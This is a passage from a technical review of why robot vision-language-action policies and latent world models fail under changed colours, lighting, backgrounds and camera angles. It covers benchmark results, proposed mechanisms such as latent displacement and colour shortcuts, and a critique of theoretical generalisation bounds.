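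OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all start from the same vision-language model, whose image encoder combines DINOv2 with a second pretrained network, SigLIP. Yet they score 4.4%, 85.8% and 59.1% respectively under new lighting. Pretrained vision therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and how each policy was developed from that shared model must matter a great deal.

### What the wrist camera contributes

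Many of these robots have two cameras, a main one that shows the whole scene and one on the wrist. Fei and colleagues suspected that the wrist camera protected some models from changes in lighting, so they tested this by blacking out images. When every camera image was black, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies were not just replaying a memorised movement. When only the main camera's image was black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera gives a stable close-up view of shapes and contacts, and that lighting changes mainly disturb the main camera's view.

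Fei and colleagues' comparison of OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera supports part of this. Removing the camera lowers success under new lighting from 85.8% to 68.2%. But OpenVLA, which also has no wrist camera, scores 4.4%. The wrist camera therefore accounts for about 18 of the 81 percentage points between OpenVLA and the full OpenVLA-OFT, and other differences account for about 64. OpenVLA-OFT predicts a series of actions at once as continuous numbers, whereas OpenVLA picks each action from a fixed list of values, but we can't tell from the table whether that is the reason. The split is approximate because they trained the version without a wrist camera themselves and took the other two models from those models' developers.

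On new backgrounds, OpenVLA-OFT scores 92.4% with the wrist camera and 92.5% without it, so the camera doesn't explain the good scores. One possible explanation is that a policy has learned roughly where to reach, in which case it may be unaffected by a new background without being good at recognising objects. When Fei and colleagues added clutter to the scene, several models kept most of their success, but they did much worse when the target object moved. When the instruction named a different object, the models usually still went for the original one.

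### Colour against camera angle

On average, the ten models lose 23 points with a new background, 30 with new lighting, 60 with a new starting pose for the arm, and 62 when the camera is moved. But WorldVLA loses more from a new background than from a new starting pose, and NORA loses more from new lighting than from a new starting pose.

These averages depend on how large the designers made each change. The benchmark can move the camera to twice its normal distance or rotate it far around the scene, and there is no obvious way to choose an equally severe background change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports the same ordering for a newer model, ABot-M0, which scores about 94% to 95% on lighting and background, 66% on camera changes and 61% on starting pose. It also notes that the categories differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't establish what causes the failures.

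Tests with graded severity help a little in comparing brightness changes with camera movement. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the GR00T-N1.7 policy's score stays roughly flat across three increasing levels of brightness change, at 62%, 66.5% and 61%, but drops from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moves further. Camera failures may also be easier to repair than their size suggests. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* describes a small adjustment to a model's visual features, learned from one example, that raised success at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%.

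Real rooms usually change in several ways at once. If a policy kept 90% of its success rate under new lighting and 80% under blur, independent effects would leave it with 72% under both. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on every pair of six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials per pair, and it consistently did worse than this multiplication predicts. Separate scores for lighting and background are therefore too optimistic for a room where both are new.

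### Retraining on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with more varied training data. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in scenes with new textures, lights, camera angles, clutter, instructions and image noise, and kept the runs that still succeeded. This takes little work because the recorded actions remain correct when only the appearance changes. They continued training OpenVLA-OFT on the resulting set of more than 20,000 recordings, whose textures and other settings differed from those in the test.

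This experiment used 10,030 tasks filtered from the original test set, so the starting scores differ somewhat from those above.

| Change | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| All seven kinds | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Retraining removed about a third of the failures under changed lighting and background, but the absolute gains were small because the model was already failing in fewer than one task in ten. The gain for camera changes was much larger. Among the model's serious weaknesses, changes in starting pose showed the smallest absolute improvement. The new data contained no examples of these changes, since a recorded movement no longer fits when the arm starts somewhere else.

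The retrained model was tested on textures that were not in its training data, but it had been trained on the same kinds of change. Its results show that this training works, but not how the model would handle a kind of change that was missing from its training.

### The standing in late 2026

Newer models have improved quickly on the full LIBERO-Plus test without training on its altered scenes. OpenVLA-OFT led the original comparison in October 2025 with 69.6%. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* gave 74.0% as the best result in February 2026, and by September *ZimaBlue* (2026) had reached 86.7%. ZimaBlue is a *world-action model*, a robot policy built on a model that predicts future images or features together with actions. It compares itself with six other recent systems:

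| Model | Lighting | Background | Camera | Starting pose | Average of all seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 78.2 | 53.7 | 16.4 | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| LingBot-VA | 82.3 | 53.1 | 40.9 | 83.0 | 69.5 |
| ABot-M0.5 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.5 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| π₀.₅ | 96.2 | 94.1 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 85.2 |
| ImageWAM-9B | 96.1 | 91.2 | 79.8 | 58.7 | 85.3 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 83.1 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
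| ZimaBlue | 98.0 | 91.5 | 58.1 | 88.9 | 86.7 |

The top score may already be out of date, since *RageVLA* (2026), from November, advertises state-of-the-art robustness on LIBERO in its full title.

Lighting and background are now the easy part of this benchmark for the best models. *StellaVLA* (2026), which averages 85.1%, describes both as near saturation. OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.3% on new backgrounds in 2025, and ZimaBlue scores slightly less. Lighting and background together make up only 22% of the tasks, so a model can raise its overall score entirely by handling cameras, poses or instructions better.

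Some recent models still fail often when the background changes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) lists Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA at about 98% success on ordinary LIBERO but roughly 53% with a new background. Simulation may also overstate how robust the leading models are, as ZimaBlue succeeded in only 57.5% of trials on a real arm with altered lighting, tablecloths and clutter.

Small differences near the top mean little, partly because papers calculate the overall score differently. ZimaBlue's table gives π₀.₅ 85.2%, an average that counts each kind of change equally. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran the official version of the same model on all 10,030 tasks and got 84.45%. Weighted by number of tasks, ZimaBlue's average is 84.4%, so the two results agree. *ELMO* (2026) also reports that the benchmark's instruction field can include leftover text from file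 names, such as a camera identifier. Unless researchers remove this text, a test of new lighting or a new camera may also change the instruction.

*CaPtain* (2026) takes a different approach, training a small model to write short programs that locate objects, measure them and move the arm. The system succeeds in 73.8% of ordinary LIBERO episodes and 66.1% of a 700-task sample from LIBERO-Plus, so it retains 90% of its success, compared with 20% to 87% for the published policies listed in the paper. However, it starts from a lower success rate, and π₀.₅ still has a much higher success rate on the altered tasks.

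High scores on LIBERO-Plus also don't carry over to every test of generalisation. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that separates familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. π₀.₅ was again the best model tested, but it scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations, while it handles about 95% of LIBERO-Plus's lighting and background changes. The two LIBERO-Gen scores don't isolate the effects of colour or lighting.

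## Why does a change that leaves the task the same break the model?

A recoloured scene has the same physics and requires the same actions, so the failure must come from how the network processes the pixels. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same model. Recolouring a frame while keeping the simulator's state fixed can prove that colour causes a failure, but not how. To establish a mechanism, an experimenter has to change it, for example by altering the training images or correcting a latent state, and then check whether the failure changes too. Such experiments are rarer, and most use small artificial tasks.

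### Displaced latent states

A planner compares latent states, so a new colour can harm planning just by shifting them. Suppose a latent state is a single number and the goal image encodes to 0. The model predicts that plan A will lead to 1 and plan B to −1.2. The cost is the squared distance to the goal, so the planner picks A. If a new colour shifts both predictions by 0.5, to 1.5 and −0.7, the planner picks B instead.

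| | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 1² = 1 | (−1.2)² = 1.44 | A |
| Both predictions shift by 0.5 | 1.5² = 2.25 | (−0.7)² = 0.49 | B |
| Both predictions and the goal shift by 0.5 | (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1 | (−0.7 − 0.5)² = 1.44 | A |

In the second row the planner switches to the worse plan, even though both plans would move the block the same way as before. A shift smaller than 0.5 would also cause the switch. For a shift of δ, A's cost minus B's cost is −0.44 + 4.4δ, so the planner prefers B once δ exceeds 0.1, which is less than a twentieth of the distance between the two outcomes.

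A real planner searches over many plans, not just two. If every prediction is 0.5 too high, the plan that scores best is one whose outcome would have encoded to −0.5 in the original colours. The search works correctly, but the plan it picks leads to the wrong place.

In the third row the goal moves too, and the costs return to their original values. This is the relevant case for the Push-T tests, where the goal image very probably had the same new colours as the current frame. Two conditions must hold for the shift to cancel. Write E(s, c) for the encoding of a scene with objects in arrangement s and colours c, and e for the shift:

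E(s, new) = E(s, old) + e, for every arrangement s

f(z + e, a) = f(z, a) + e, for every latent state z and action a

The first condition requires the new colour to shift every image's encoding by the same amount, e, wherever the objects are. A nonlinear encoder need not do this. Suppose its output is the block's position multiplied by the contrast between the block and the canvas. If a darker canvas halves the contrast from 1 to 0.5, the outputs for positions 2 and 4 drop from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The first changes by 1 and the second by 2, so no single e describes both.

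The second condition is that the predictor passes the shift along unchanged. Even a linear predictor can fail to do this. If f(z, a) = 0.8z + a, the shift shrinks by a fifth at every step, and only a third of it is left after five steps. The goal comes straight from the encoder, so it keeps the whole shift. With an initial shift of −0.5, plan A would then have a cost of 1.79 and plan B a cost of 0.75, so the planner would again pick B. A nonlinear predictor is even less reliable, because it was never trained on the latent states that the new colour produces.

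Hristov and colleagues measured how much of the shift cancels in LeWorldModel by painting the block blue or orange in 256 Push-T episodes, with the simulator's state held fixed. The prediction error was 0.493 higher for blue than for orange when they repainted only the frame the model had to predict, but only 0.111 higher when they repainted every frame, including the ones it predicts from. So a colour change harms predictions much less when it is present throughout than when it appears suddenly, but it still harms them.

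They also compared the directions in which the colour change moved the predictor's output and the encoded frame. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.92 to 0.93 for the block and 0.71 to 0.82 for the dot. At 0.92, the part of the shift that cannot cancel is still about 40% as long as the whole shift, and at 0.71 it is about 70%. These figures are for a single prediction, while the planner chains five.

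The shifts can also be large compared with the effects that a planner has to detect. In DINO-WM, rotating the hue of the predicted frame by 60 degrees raised the error by 0.050, whereas giving the model the opposite action raised it by 0.003. Hristov and colleagues had matched the two changes for how much they altered the pixels. But shifts can be fairly uniform, and uniform shifts could cancel. In one of the later layers of V-JEPA2, a large video model, hue changes moved different scenes in similar directions, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that every scene moves in the same direction.

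These interventions show that colour displaces latent states and that the displacement only partly cancels. Hristov and colleagues didn't run a planner, so the claim that displaced states lead to bad plans rests on the algebra. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* (2026) comes closer to testing that claim, though with new block shapes instead of new colours. It updates a world model during each episode, finds that the fast updates mainly track an offset, and reports much better planning as a result. Part of the offset is specific to each episode. Carrying the fast updates over between episodes, instead of resetting them, lowered the success rate by 10 to 11 points. A single correction worked out in advance would probably miss that part.

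### Slow features

Displacement explains what goes wrong once an encoder is sensitive to colour, while the slow-feature argument is about why training would produce such an encoder. Sobal and colleagues made this argument in 2022, three years before PLDM, in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They pointed out that a JEPA can score perfectly by learning only the background.

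Imagine training videos in which a dot moves over a background of random noise. Each video has its own noise pattern, which stays fixed from the first frame to the last. Let the encoder copy some of the noise values into the latent state and ignore the dot, and let the predictor return its input unchanged. Then:

- The prediction error is zero, because the noise in the next frame is the same as in this one.
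- The penalty for latent features that don't vary is zero, because the noise differs between videos.
- The penalty for features that duplicate one another is zero, because the noise values are independent.

The total loss is zero even though the latent state has no information about the dot. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty wouldn't prevent this either, because copied Gaussian noise satisfies it exactly.

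A useless encoder can get a perfect score, but training might not find it. Sobal and colleagues therefore trained models on a million such sequences and tried to read the dot's position from the latent state with a single linear layer. The JEPA models did well when the noise changed in every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, even after separate tuning for each noise level. An extra motionless dot caused a similar drop. Models trained to reconstruct the pixels still worked with fixed noise up to one and a half times the brightness of the dot. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the experimenters changed only how the background behaved over time, and the information in the encoder's output changed too.

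Newer models have the same weakness. *MotionJEPA* (2026) tested what LeWorldModel retains from the video game Pong. The score, which rarely changes, could be recovered almost perfectly, with an error of 0.002. The error was 1.00 for both the ball and the bats, worse than a random baseline's errors of 0.72 and 0.48.

"Slow" isn't quite the right word, though. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls, one that bounces by itself and one that moves only when the agent pushes it. The model's latent states kept information about the ball that was always moving but lost the one the agent was supposed to steer. Distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the position of the bouncing ball and almost exactly zero with that of the controlled one.

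*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) proves a more general rule. Of all the sets of features that would fill the latent state, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the one whose present values carry the most information about its own next values. A ten-bit background pattern gives ten bits about the next frame if it stays the same throughout a video, but none if it changes at random, in which case the encoder drops it unless it helps to predict something else. For example, a traffic light is hard to predict, but the model may keep it because it helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. In image sequences built to test this, an unpredictable feature became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting the other features.

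The rule also shows that the slow-feature argument doesn't apply to Push-T, where the canvas is white in every training episode. A feature that never varies is worth zero bits, so training doesn't reward LeWorldModel for encoding the canvas colour, and the argument can't by itself explain why the model fails on a red canvas. The model fails there because nothing in training taught the encoder to ignore the canvas either. The argument applies when backgrounds differ between episodes but stay constant within each one, as they would for a robot that collects data in many rooms.

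This problem doesn't apply directly to DINO-WM, whose encoder was frozen before any training on control data, but that encoder has a related one. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) examined the features that DINOv2 and two similar networks, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, produce for a maze navigation task. In all three networks, the first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most, mainly encodes background and layout. When they showed three maze positions against each of three backgrounds, the DINOv2 features separated along this direction by background, even for identical positions.

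A planning cost that adds up squared differences in every direction gives most weight to the directions with the largest differences. Background could therefore swamp the position of the agent whenever it fails to cancel between the prediction and the goal. Toso and colleagues did find that DINO-WM's success in the maze fell from 80% to 48% under the strongest colour gradient. But the link between that fall and the first principal component is a correlation. They changed the backgrounds, which shows that the features respond to them, and did not remove this one direction from DINO-WM to see whether planning recovered. They add that the pattern may not hold for every encoder or environment. (Their own remedy, a trained layer that maps states with similar dynamics to similar codes, changes much more than one direction.)

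### Colour as the cue to identity

A model can rely on colour, as well as having it leak into the latent state as a nuisance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses colour to tell the block from the anchor in Push-T. It could instead watch which one moves, but colour is a quicker cue and is always correct in training. Wang and colleagues give this reliance on colour as the likely reason their adaptation method helped only modestly with a red block or a red anchor, though they did not test it separately.

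Hristov and colleagues chose their colours with this idea in mind. A blue block has the colour that identifies the dot, while the orange appears nowhere in Push-T. They matched the two colours for the number of pixels changed and the size of the change. When they repainted only the predicted frame, blue gave a higher error than orange in 233 of 256 episodes. Painting the dot in the block's grey gave a higher error than painting it in a new purple in 245 episodes. When they repainted every frame, the counts fell to 191 and 164.

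A borrowed colour is therefore worse for LeWorldModel's predictions than an equally large change to an unfamiliar colour. This would make sense if the model identifies objects by colour, but there are other explanations. Nearly all of the difference in the single-frame test came from the encoder, whose output changed more for blue than for orange. The encoder may be more sensitive to blue because it learned to track a blue dot, without representing that dot as the agent. Hristov and colleagues leave the question open. A planning test comparing a grey anchor with an equally conspicuous one in an unfamiliar colour would come closer to answering it.

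Policies provide more direct evidence that a model can identify an object by its colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that learned to reach a goal object and then had to choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. It reproduces an earlier finding that such agents follow the colour, but shows that a different random seed in training can make them prefer shape instead. It traces the behaviour to the channel (red, green or blue) through which an agent detects the object, which is arbitrary because training never required a particular one. Since the seed can change the result, the lack of repeated training runs is a real weakness of the Push-T colour scores.

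The same thing could easily happen on Push-T. In the green channel, the light green anchor is almost as bright as the white canvas, whereas the grey T and blue dot are darker. Using only this channel would be a convenient way for a network to solve the task, because the T and the dot would stand out and the anchor would almost disappear. This shortcut would also fit LeWorldModel's results in the colour-wheel sweep, because a green canvas stays bright in the green channel, whereas the harmful reds, blues and purples go dark. A red anchor would go dark too, and look like a second block. This is only a conjecture, but it is easy to test. If it is right, yellow and cyan canvases, which are also bright in the green channel, should be about as harmless as green ones.

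### Shortcuts in policies

A *shortcut* is a cue that goes along with the right action throughout training but isn't part of the task, such as colour when it is used to identify an object. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in agents that play Atari games. Their test suite, HackAtari, alters a game while it runs by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of its more than 200 variations are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent fails on an easier game, added difficulty can't be the reason.

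The agents tested had trained only on the original games. For comparison, people recruited through an online platform each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 more minutes and then played the altered version for 15. In the table, PPO is the algorithm used in KAGE-Bench, DQN is an older method that learns the value of each action, and IMPALA is a method designed for training on many machines, used here with a more complex network.

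| Change | PPO | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's figure turns red | 99 to −1 | 92 to −2 | 94 to −3 | −3 to −1 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 to 4 | 123 to 4 | 303 to 76 | 8 to 10 |
| Breakout: all the blocks turn red | 391 to 413 | 123 to 144 | 303 to 247 | Not tested |
| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 to 368 | 14,030 to 439 | 17,421 to 721 | Not tested |
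| Pong: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 to −15 | 19 to −15 | 9 to 6 | −15 to −12 |

In River Raid, all three agents scored well below the 1,476 points that random button presses earn in the recoloured game. In Breakout, recolouring the blocks did PPO and DQN no harm, but recolouring the paddle and ball almost wiped out their scores, even though the blocks cover far more of the screen. The damage therefore depends on whether the change affects something the agent uses to choose its actions, not on how many pixels change.

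The comparison with people gives limited evidence that the colour changes make the games no harder. The participants were beginners who averaged −3 in Boxing, no better than random play, so their score had little room to fall. They beat random play in Breakout, but they played the altered version last, after more practice. People improved on 13 of the 15 altered games across the study, but most of those alterations changed how the game behaves. A better argument that a red paddle makes Breakout no harder is that the rules and the ball's motion stay the same.

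Delfosse and colleagues converted the images to greyscale before their PPO agents saw them, as is common for Atari, so the agents saw red only as a different shade of grey. If that shade is close to the background's, the figure partly disappears for the agent, while a person still sees it clearly in colour. Some of the loss in performance may therefore come from low contrast rather than from a learned shortcut. Measuring the contrast that remains after the conversion would separate the two causes.

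To narrow down the fault, Delfosse and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive a list of the objects and their positions instead of pixels. These agents scored 87 in Boxing whether or not the player was red. This is unsurprising, since they receive no colour information, but it shows that the ordinary agents fail at turning pixels into information about objects, because only the player's colour had changed.

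The Pong result is the clearest example of a shortcut, although it involves a change in the opponent's behaviour rather than the game's appearance. In the original game the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good estimate of the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents use it this way. When Delfosse and colleagues held the paddle still while the ball came towards the agent, PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, even though its opponent had become less active.

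Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, would not have revealed this. For PPO agents playing Pong, the maps had marked the ball and both paddles, so anyone studying them would have concluded that the agents relied on the ball.

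## What would a model need in order to work in colours it has never seen?

A policy will do as well in new colours as in old ones if it acts the same way in the same physical situation, whatever the colours. Cherepanov and colleagues prove a precise version of this, and Lyu and colleagues try to bound the loss in performance when the condition holds only roughly. Training may still fail to produce such a policy, because recordings in one set of colours don't determine what a network does in another. Some tasks also require a policy to respond to colour.

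### A colour change as a change of state policy

A policy π(a | o) gives the probability of action a for an image o, not for a physical state s. But the state and the visual setting ξ together fix how likely each image is. Averaging the policy over those images gives a policy over states, which Cherepanov and colleagues call the *induced state policy*:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

Suppose the correct move in some state is left. In steady light, the camera always produces the same image, and the policy goes left with probability 0.9. Under a flickering lamp, 70% of frames look as before, but 30% are so bright that the policy goes left with probability only 0.2. The induced state policy then goes left with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

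The theorem is that running π on images produces the same distribution of states and actions as running π_ξ directly on states. The proof goes one step at a time. Both processes start from the same distribution of states. In any state, both choose each action with probability π_ξ(a | s), by definition. The next state depends on the current state and the action, not on the image, so if the two processes match at one step they also match at the next. Therefore

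J(π; ξ) − J(π; ξ′) = J(π_ξ) − J(π_ξ′)

where the right-hand side compares two policies in a single world without images. An appearance shift is exactly a swap of one state policy for another. The same goes for success rate, distance travelled and any other measure that depends only on states and actions.

If the two state policies are equal, performance must be equal too. The encoder can still record in the latent state that the block is red, as long as this information never changes the action.

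The state policies don't have to be equal across colours, though. A robot that passes an obstacle on the left in one colour and on the right in another may succeed equally often in both. Differences also do no harm in states the robot never reaches, or where it can correct a mistake later.

The theorem covers only policies without memory, which choose each action from the current image alone. A policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on what it saw earlier, so its behaviour is not a function of the current state alone. This excludes the Push-T planner that carries out 25 actions from one image. One can extend the argument to policies with memory by treating the memory as part of the state and each memory update as part of the action. The new colours must then change neither the robot's movements nor the contents of the memory.

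A related mistake is to average policies over colours that stay fixed within an episode. In a task that requires two steps left or two steps right, a policy that always goes left on a red canvas and right on a blue one succeeds every time. A state policy averaged over both colours would choose a direction at random at each step and succeed half the time. The theorem therefore applies to each colour separately, and one should average the results rather than the policies.

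### How close is close enough?

Real networks will rarely behave identically in two colours. Suppose that in every state the two state policies differ by at most α in total variation, which means that their choices can be paired to agree with probability at least 1 − α. Paired runs then stay identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − α)^T, so the success rates differ by at most

1 − (1 − α)^T

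In the worst case, where a single wrong action decides the outcome, α = 1% allows a difference of up to 39.5 percentage points over a 50-step episode, and α = 0.1% allows up to 4.9.

The formula is useless for many robots because it treats movements of 10.0 and 10.1 millimetres as simply different. A deterministic policy that changes every movement slightly would have α = 1. A useful bound for such robots has to account for the distance between actions.

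Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound of this kind. They assume a deterministic policy that acts on an encoder's output, and they assume that everything is smooth. If the input to the policy changes by some distance, the action changes by at most L_π times that distance, and similar constants limit the encoder, the reward and the physics. The key quantity is ϱ, the furthest that the new appearance moves the encoder's output for any frame:

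‖φ(f(s)) − φ(s)‖ ≤ ϱ for every s

Here φ is the encoder, s is the original image (their notation doesn't separate images from states) and f is the function that alters its appearance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between test performance and average training performance is at most the sum of these terms:

| Term | What it covers | In an appearance shift |
|---|---|---|
| λζ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) | Physics that differs by up to ζ per step | Zero |
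| λε Σ γᵗνᵗ | Starting states that differ by up to ε | Zero |
| L_r L_π ϱ (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) | Displacement of the representation | Remains |
| O(L_J K √(m/n)) + O(r_max √(log(1/δ)/n)) | Chance in the n training episodes | Remains, but shrinks as n grows |

L_r limits how strongly the reward responds to the action, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy has m parameters, K limits their size, and L_J limits how fast the total reward changes with them. λ and ν combine several smoothness constants, and ν limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step.

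Lyu and colleagues conclude that ϱ matters most because designers can't control differences in physics or starting states. The case is stronger when only appearance changes, because those differences are zero. With enough training episodes, only the displacement term is left. If L_r L_π = 2, ϱ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and an episode has 1,000 steps, that term is 20, while the largest possible discounted total is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1.

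### What is wrong with the bound

The upper bound shows that a small displacement is sufficient for a small gap. It doesn't show that a small displacement is necessary, although Lyu and colleagues write that it is. A large displacement may be harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the policy's actions.

The size of ϱ also means little without L_π, because halving every encoder output and doubling the weights that receive them halves ϱ but leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged.

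More seriously, the proof compares the old and new actions at the same states, as if the robot never carried out the new ones. If the reward depends only on where the robot is, L_r is zero, and so is the displacement term, however badly the new colours affect the actions. But a robot that steers slightly too far left at every step will end up in the wrong place.

The same assumptions can repair the bound. A displacement of ϱ changes the action by at most L_π ϱ, and so changes the next state by at most L_a L_π ϱ, where L_a limits how strongly the next state responds to the action. This is equivalent to changing the physics by that amount, so the repaired bound needs an extra copy of the physics term with ζ = L_a L_π ϱ. The extra term is also zero when ϱ is zero, so displacement is still the central quantity, but its effects can now accumulate. If ν is 1.1, the deviation after 50 steps could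 reach about 1,164 times its size after one step. If ν is 0.9, it can never exceed ten times that size.

Even the repaired bound fits some systems poorly. A planner isn't smooth, since a tiny shift in latent states can change which plan it chooses, as with plans A and B earlier. Success isn't smooth either, because moving a block slightly past the permitted distance turns a success into a failure.

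### Does the evidence support it?

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with six reinforcement learning methods on simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They recorded each trained policy in the original scene, then recoloured the frames or replaced the background with videos. They measured how much these alterations changed the encoder's output and the action, using 100 episodes and five random seeds.

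DrQ, which uses simple image augmentation and is known to generalise poorly, generally showed the largest changes in both encoder outputs and actions. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise better, showed small changes on most tasks. This agrees with the theory, but the six methods differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that displacement causes the failures. The changes in action are better evidence because all six methods control the same body, while their encoders use different scales.

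Lyu and colleagues did not compute the bound and compare it with a measured loss. Because they reused recorded paths, their measurements, like the proof, leave out the drift. They checked the policy's smoothness by sampling 10,000 pairs of frames and taking the largest ratio of action change to representation change, but this check couldn't have failed because any finite sample has a largest ratio.

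No later work seems to test the bound directly. The closest is *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which also treats behaviour in the training and test scenes as two policies in one environment. Its method penalises differences between the actions chosen for original and altered images. The method had the smallest measured difference in actions and the best scores, but it also adds other components, so the cause of these results isn't clear. The paper's formula is too optimistic because it makes the lost reward shrink with the square of the difference between the policies. If a policy loses 1% of its reward by choosing badly in 1% of steps, halving those errors halves the loss rather than quartering it.

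Two other papers use related quantities but don't settle the question. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) measures visual generalisation by how much a novelty score computed from the encoder's output differs between demonstration and test scenes, which assumes that this difference reflects generalisation. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound based on how much a policy's features reveal about which training level it is in. The bound compares the training levels with the full distribution they come from, so it gives no guarantee for colours outside that distribution.

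### Why the data can't decide

These conditions describe a model that works in new colours, but not how training could produce one. Suppose every training block is grey, ignoring the anchor for simplicity. One rule finds the block by looking for grey pixels, and another looks for a T shape. Both give the right position in every training frame, so they produce the same actions and the same loss. Even a million more episodes with grey blocks would not distinguish them. The rules disagree only when the block changes colour. If it turns red, the first rule finds nothing, while the second still finds the block.

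The network's design and random starting weights help determine which rule it learns, as with the agents that followed colour or shape depending on the seed. It could also learn a third rule, such as "find whatever isn't white". That rule would also work on a red block but fail when the canvas changes, so success on red would not prove that the model tracks shape.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, study a related problem in which an irrelevant factor does vary but is tied to a relevant one. Take two equally large datasets with no colours and no block positions in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information that colour and position carry about each other is

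4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of colours and positions within both datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one colour and one position, C is 0 and colour reveals position completely. With four equally common colours and four equally common positions in each, C is 8 and the value drops to a third.

If every block is grey, this measure is zero, because a colour that never changes carries no information about position. But the grey-pixel rule still fits the data, so a dataset must contain more than one colour as well as avoid misleading links between colour and action.

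Xing and colleagues tested their argument with camera angle, which isn't an appearance shift as defined here, though the same logic applies. They fine-tuned π₀ on a real arm with two sets of recordings, each pairing one camera angle with one object and instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the policy often acted on the camera angle rather than the instruction, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding recordings of a third object from both angles raised success to 75%.

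More variety can also make a model generalise worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, and a smaller model, MiniVLA, saw its success rate on new pairings of task and angle fall to zero. Similarly, giving each kind of block its own colour would add variety, but a model could then identify the blocks by colour alone.

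Grey-block recordings fit more than one rule, so something else has to determine which one the model learns. Adding red blocks to the training data rules out the grey-pixel rule, but "grey or red pixels" still fits. Still, varying the training backgrounds in KAGE-Bench greatly reduced the loss on new backgrounds. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, however, that designers have to know what may change at test time to choose suitable image alterations.

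Pretraining on images of objects in many colours may teach a model to rely on shape rather than colour before it trains on robot data. A designer can also build in this preference, for example by giving the network only outlines. Alternatively, the robot can gather evidence during the test, since a red T that moves when pushed is probably the block. To use that evidence, the model needs either memory or weight updates, but a test that allows weight updates is no longer zero-shot.

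### When ignoring colour is the mistake

A policy that ignores colour completely can't reliably find a target identified only by its colour. Suppose a robot is told to pick up the red ball in two scenes that are identical except that a red ball and a blue ball have swapped colours. It has to reach for a different position in each scene, but a policy that ignores colour must behave the same way in both. If it picks the correct ball with probability p in the first scene, it succeeds with probability at most 1 − p in the second, so its average success across the two can't exceed 50%.

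Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) observed almost exactly this in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, for a real robot arm, and tried to make it robust to coloured spotlights by altering the training images. One version varied hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, and the other varied all of these except hue.

| Training images | Choose the red or blue ball, normal light | Same task, spotlight | Pick up the only ball, spotlight |
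|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8 | 21.3 | 0 |
| All properties varied | 48.8 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
| Hue kept fixed | 95.0 | 88.8 | 67.5 |

With all properties varied, the robot did much better under the spotlight when there was only one ball. But when it had to choose between two balls, it succeeded about half the time even in normal light, and 90% of its failures came from grasping the ball of the wrong colour. The fall from 78.8% to 48.8% is about four standard errors with 80 trials each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

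An ordinary benchmark would not have shown the damage, because few tasks in such benchmarks require a robot to distinguish identical shapes by colour. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the model trained with all properties varied scored 89.8%, against 89.4% for the model trained on unaltered images. When the images were greyscale, the first model still scored 90.5%, while the second dropped to 10%.

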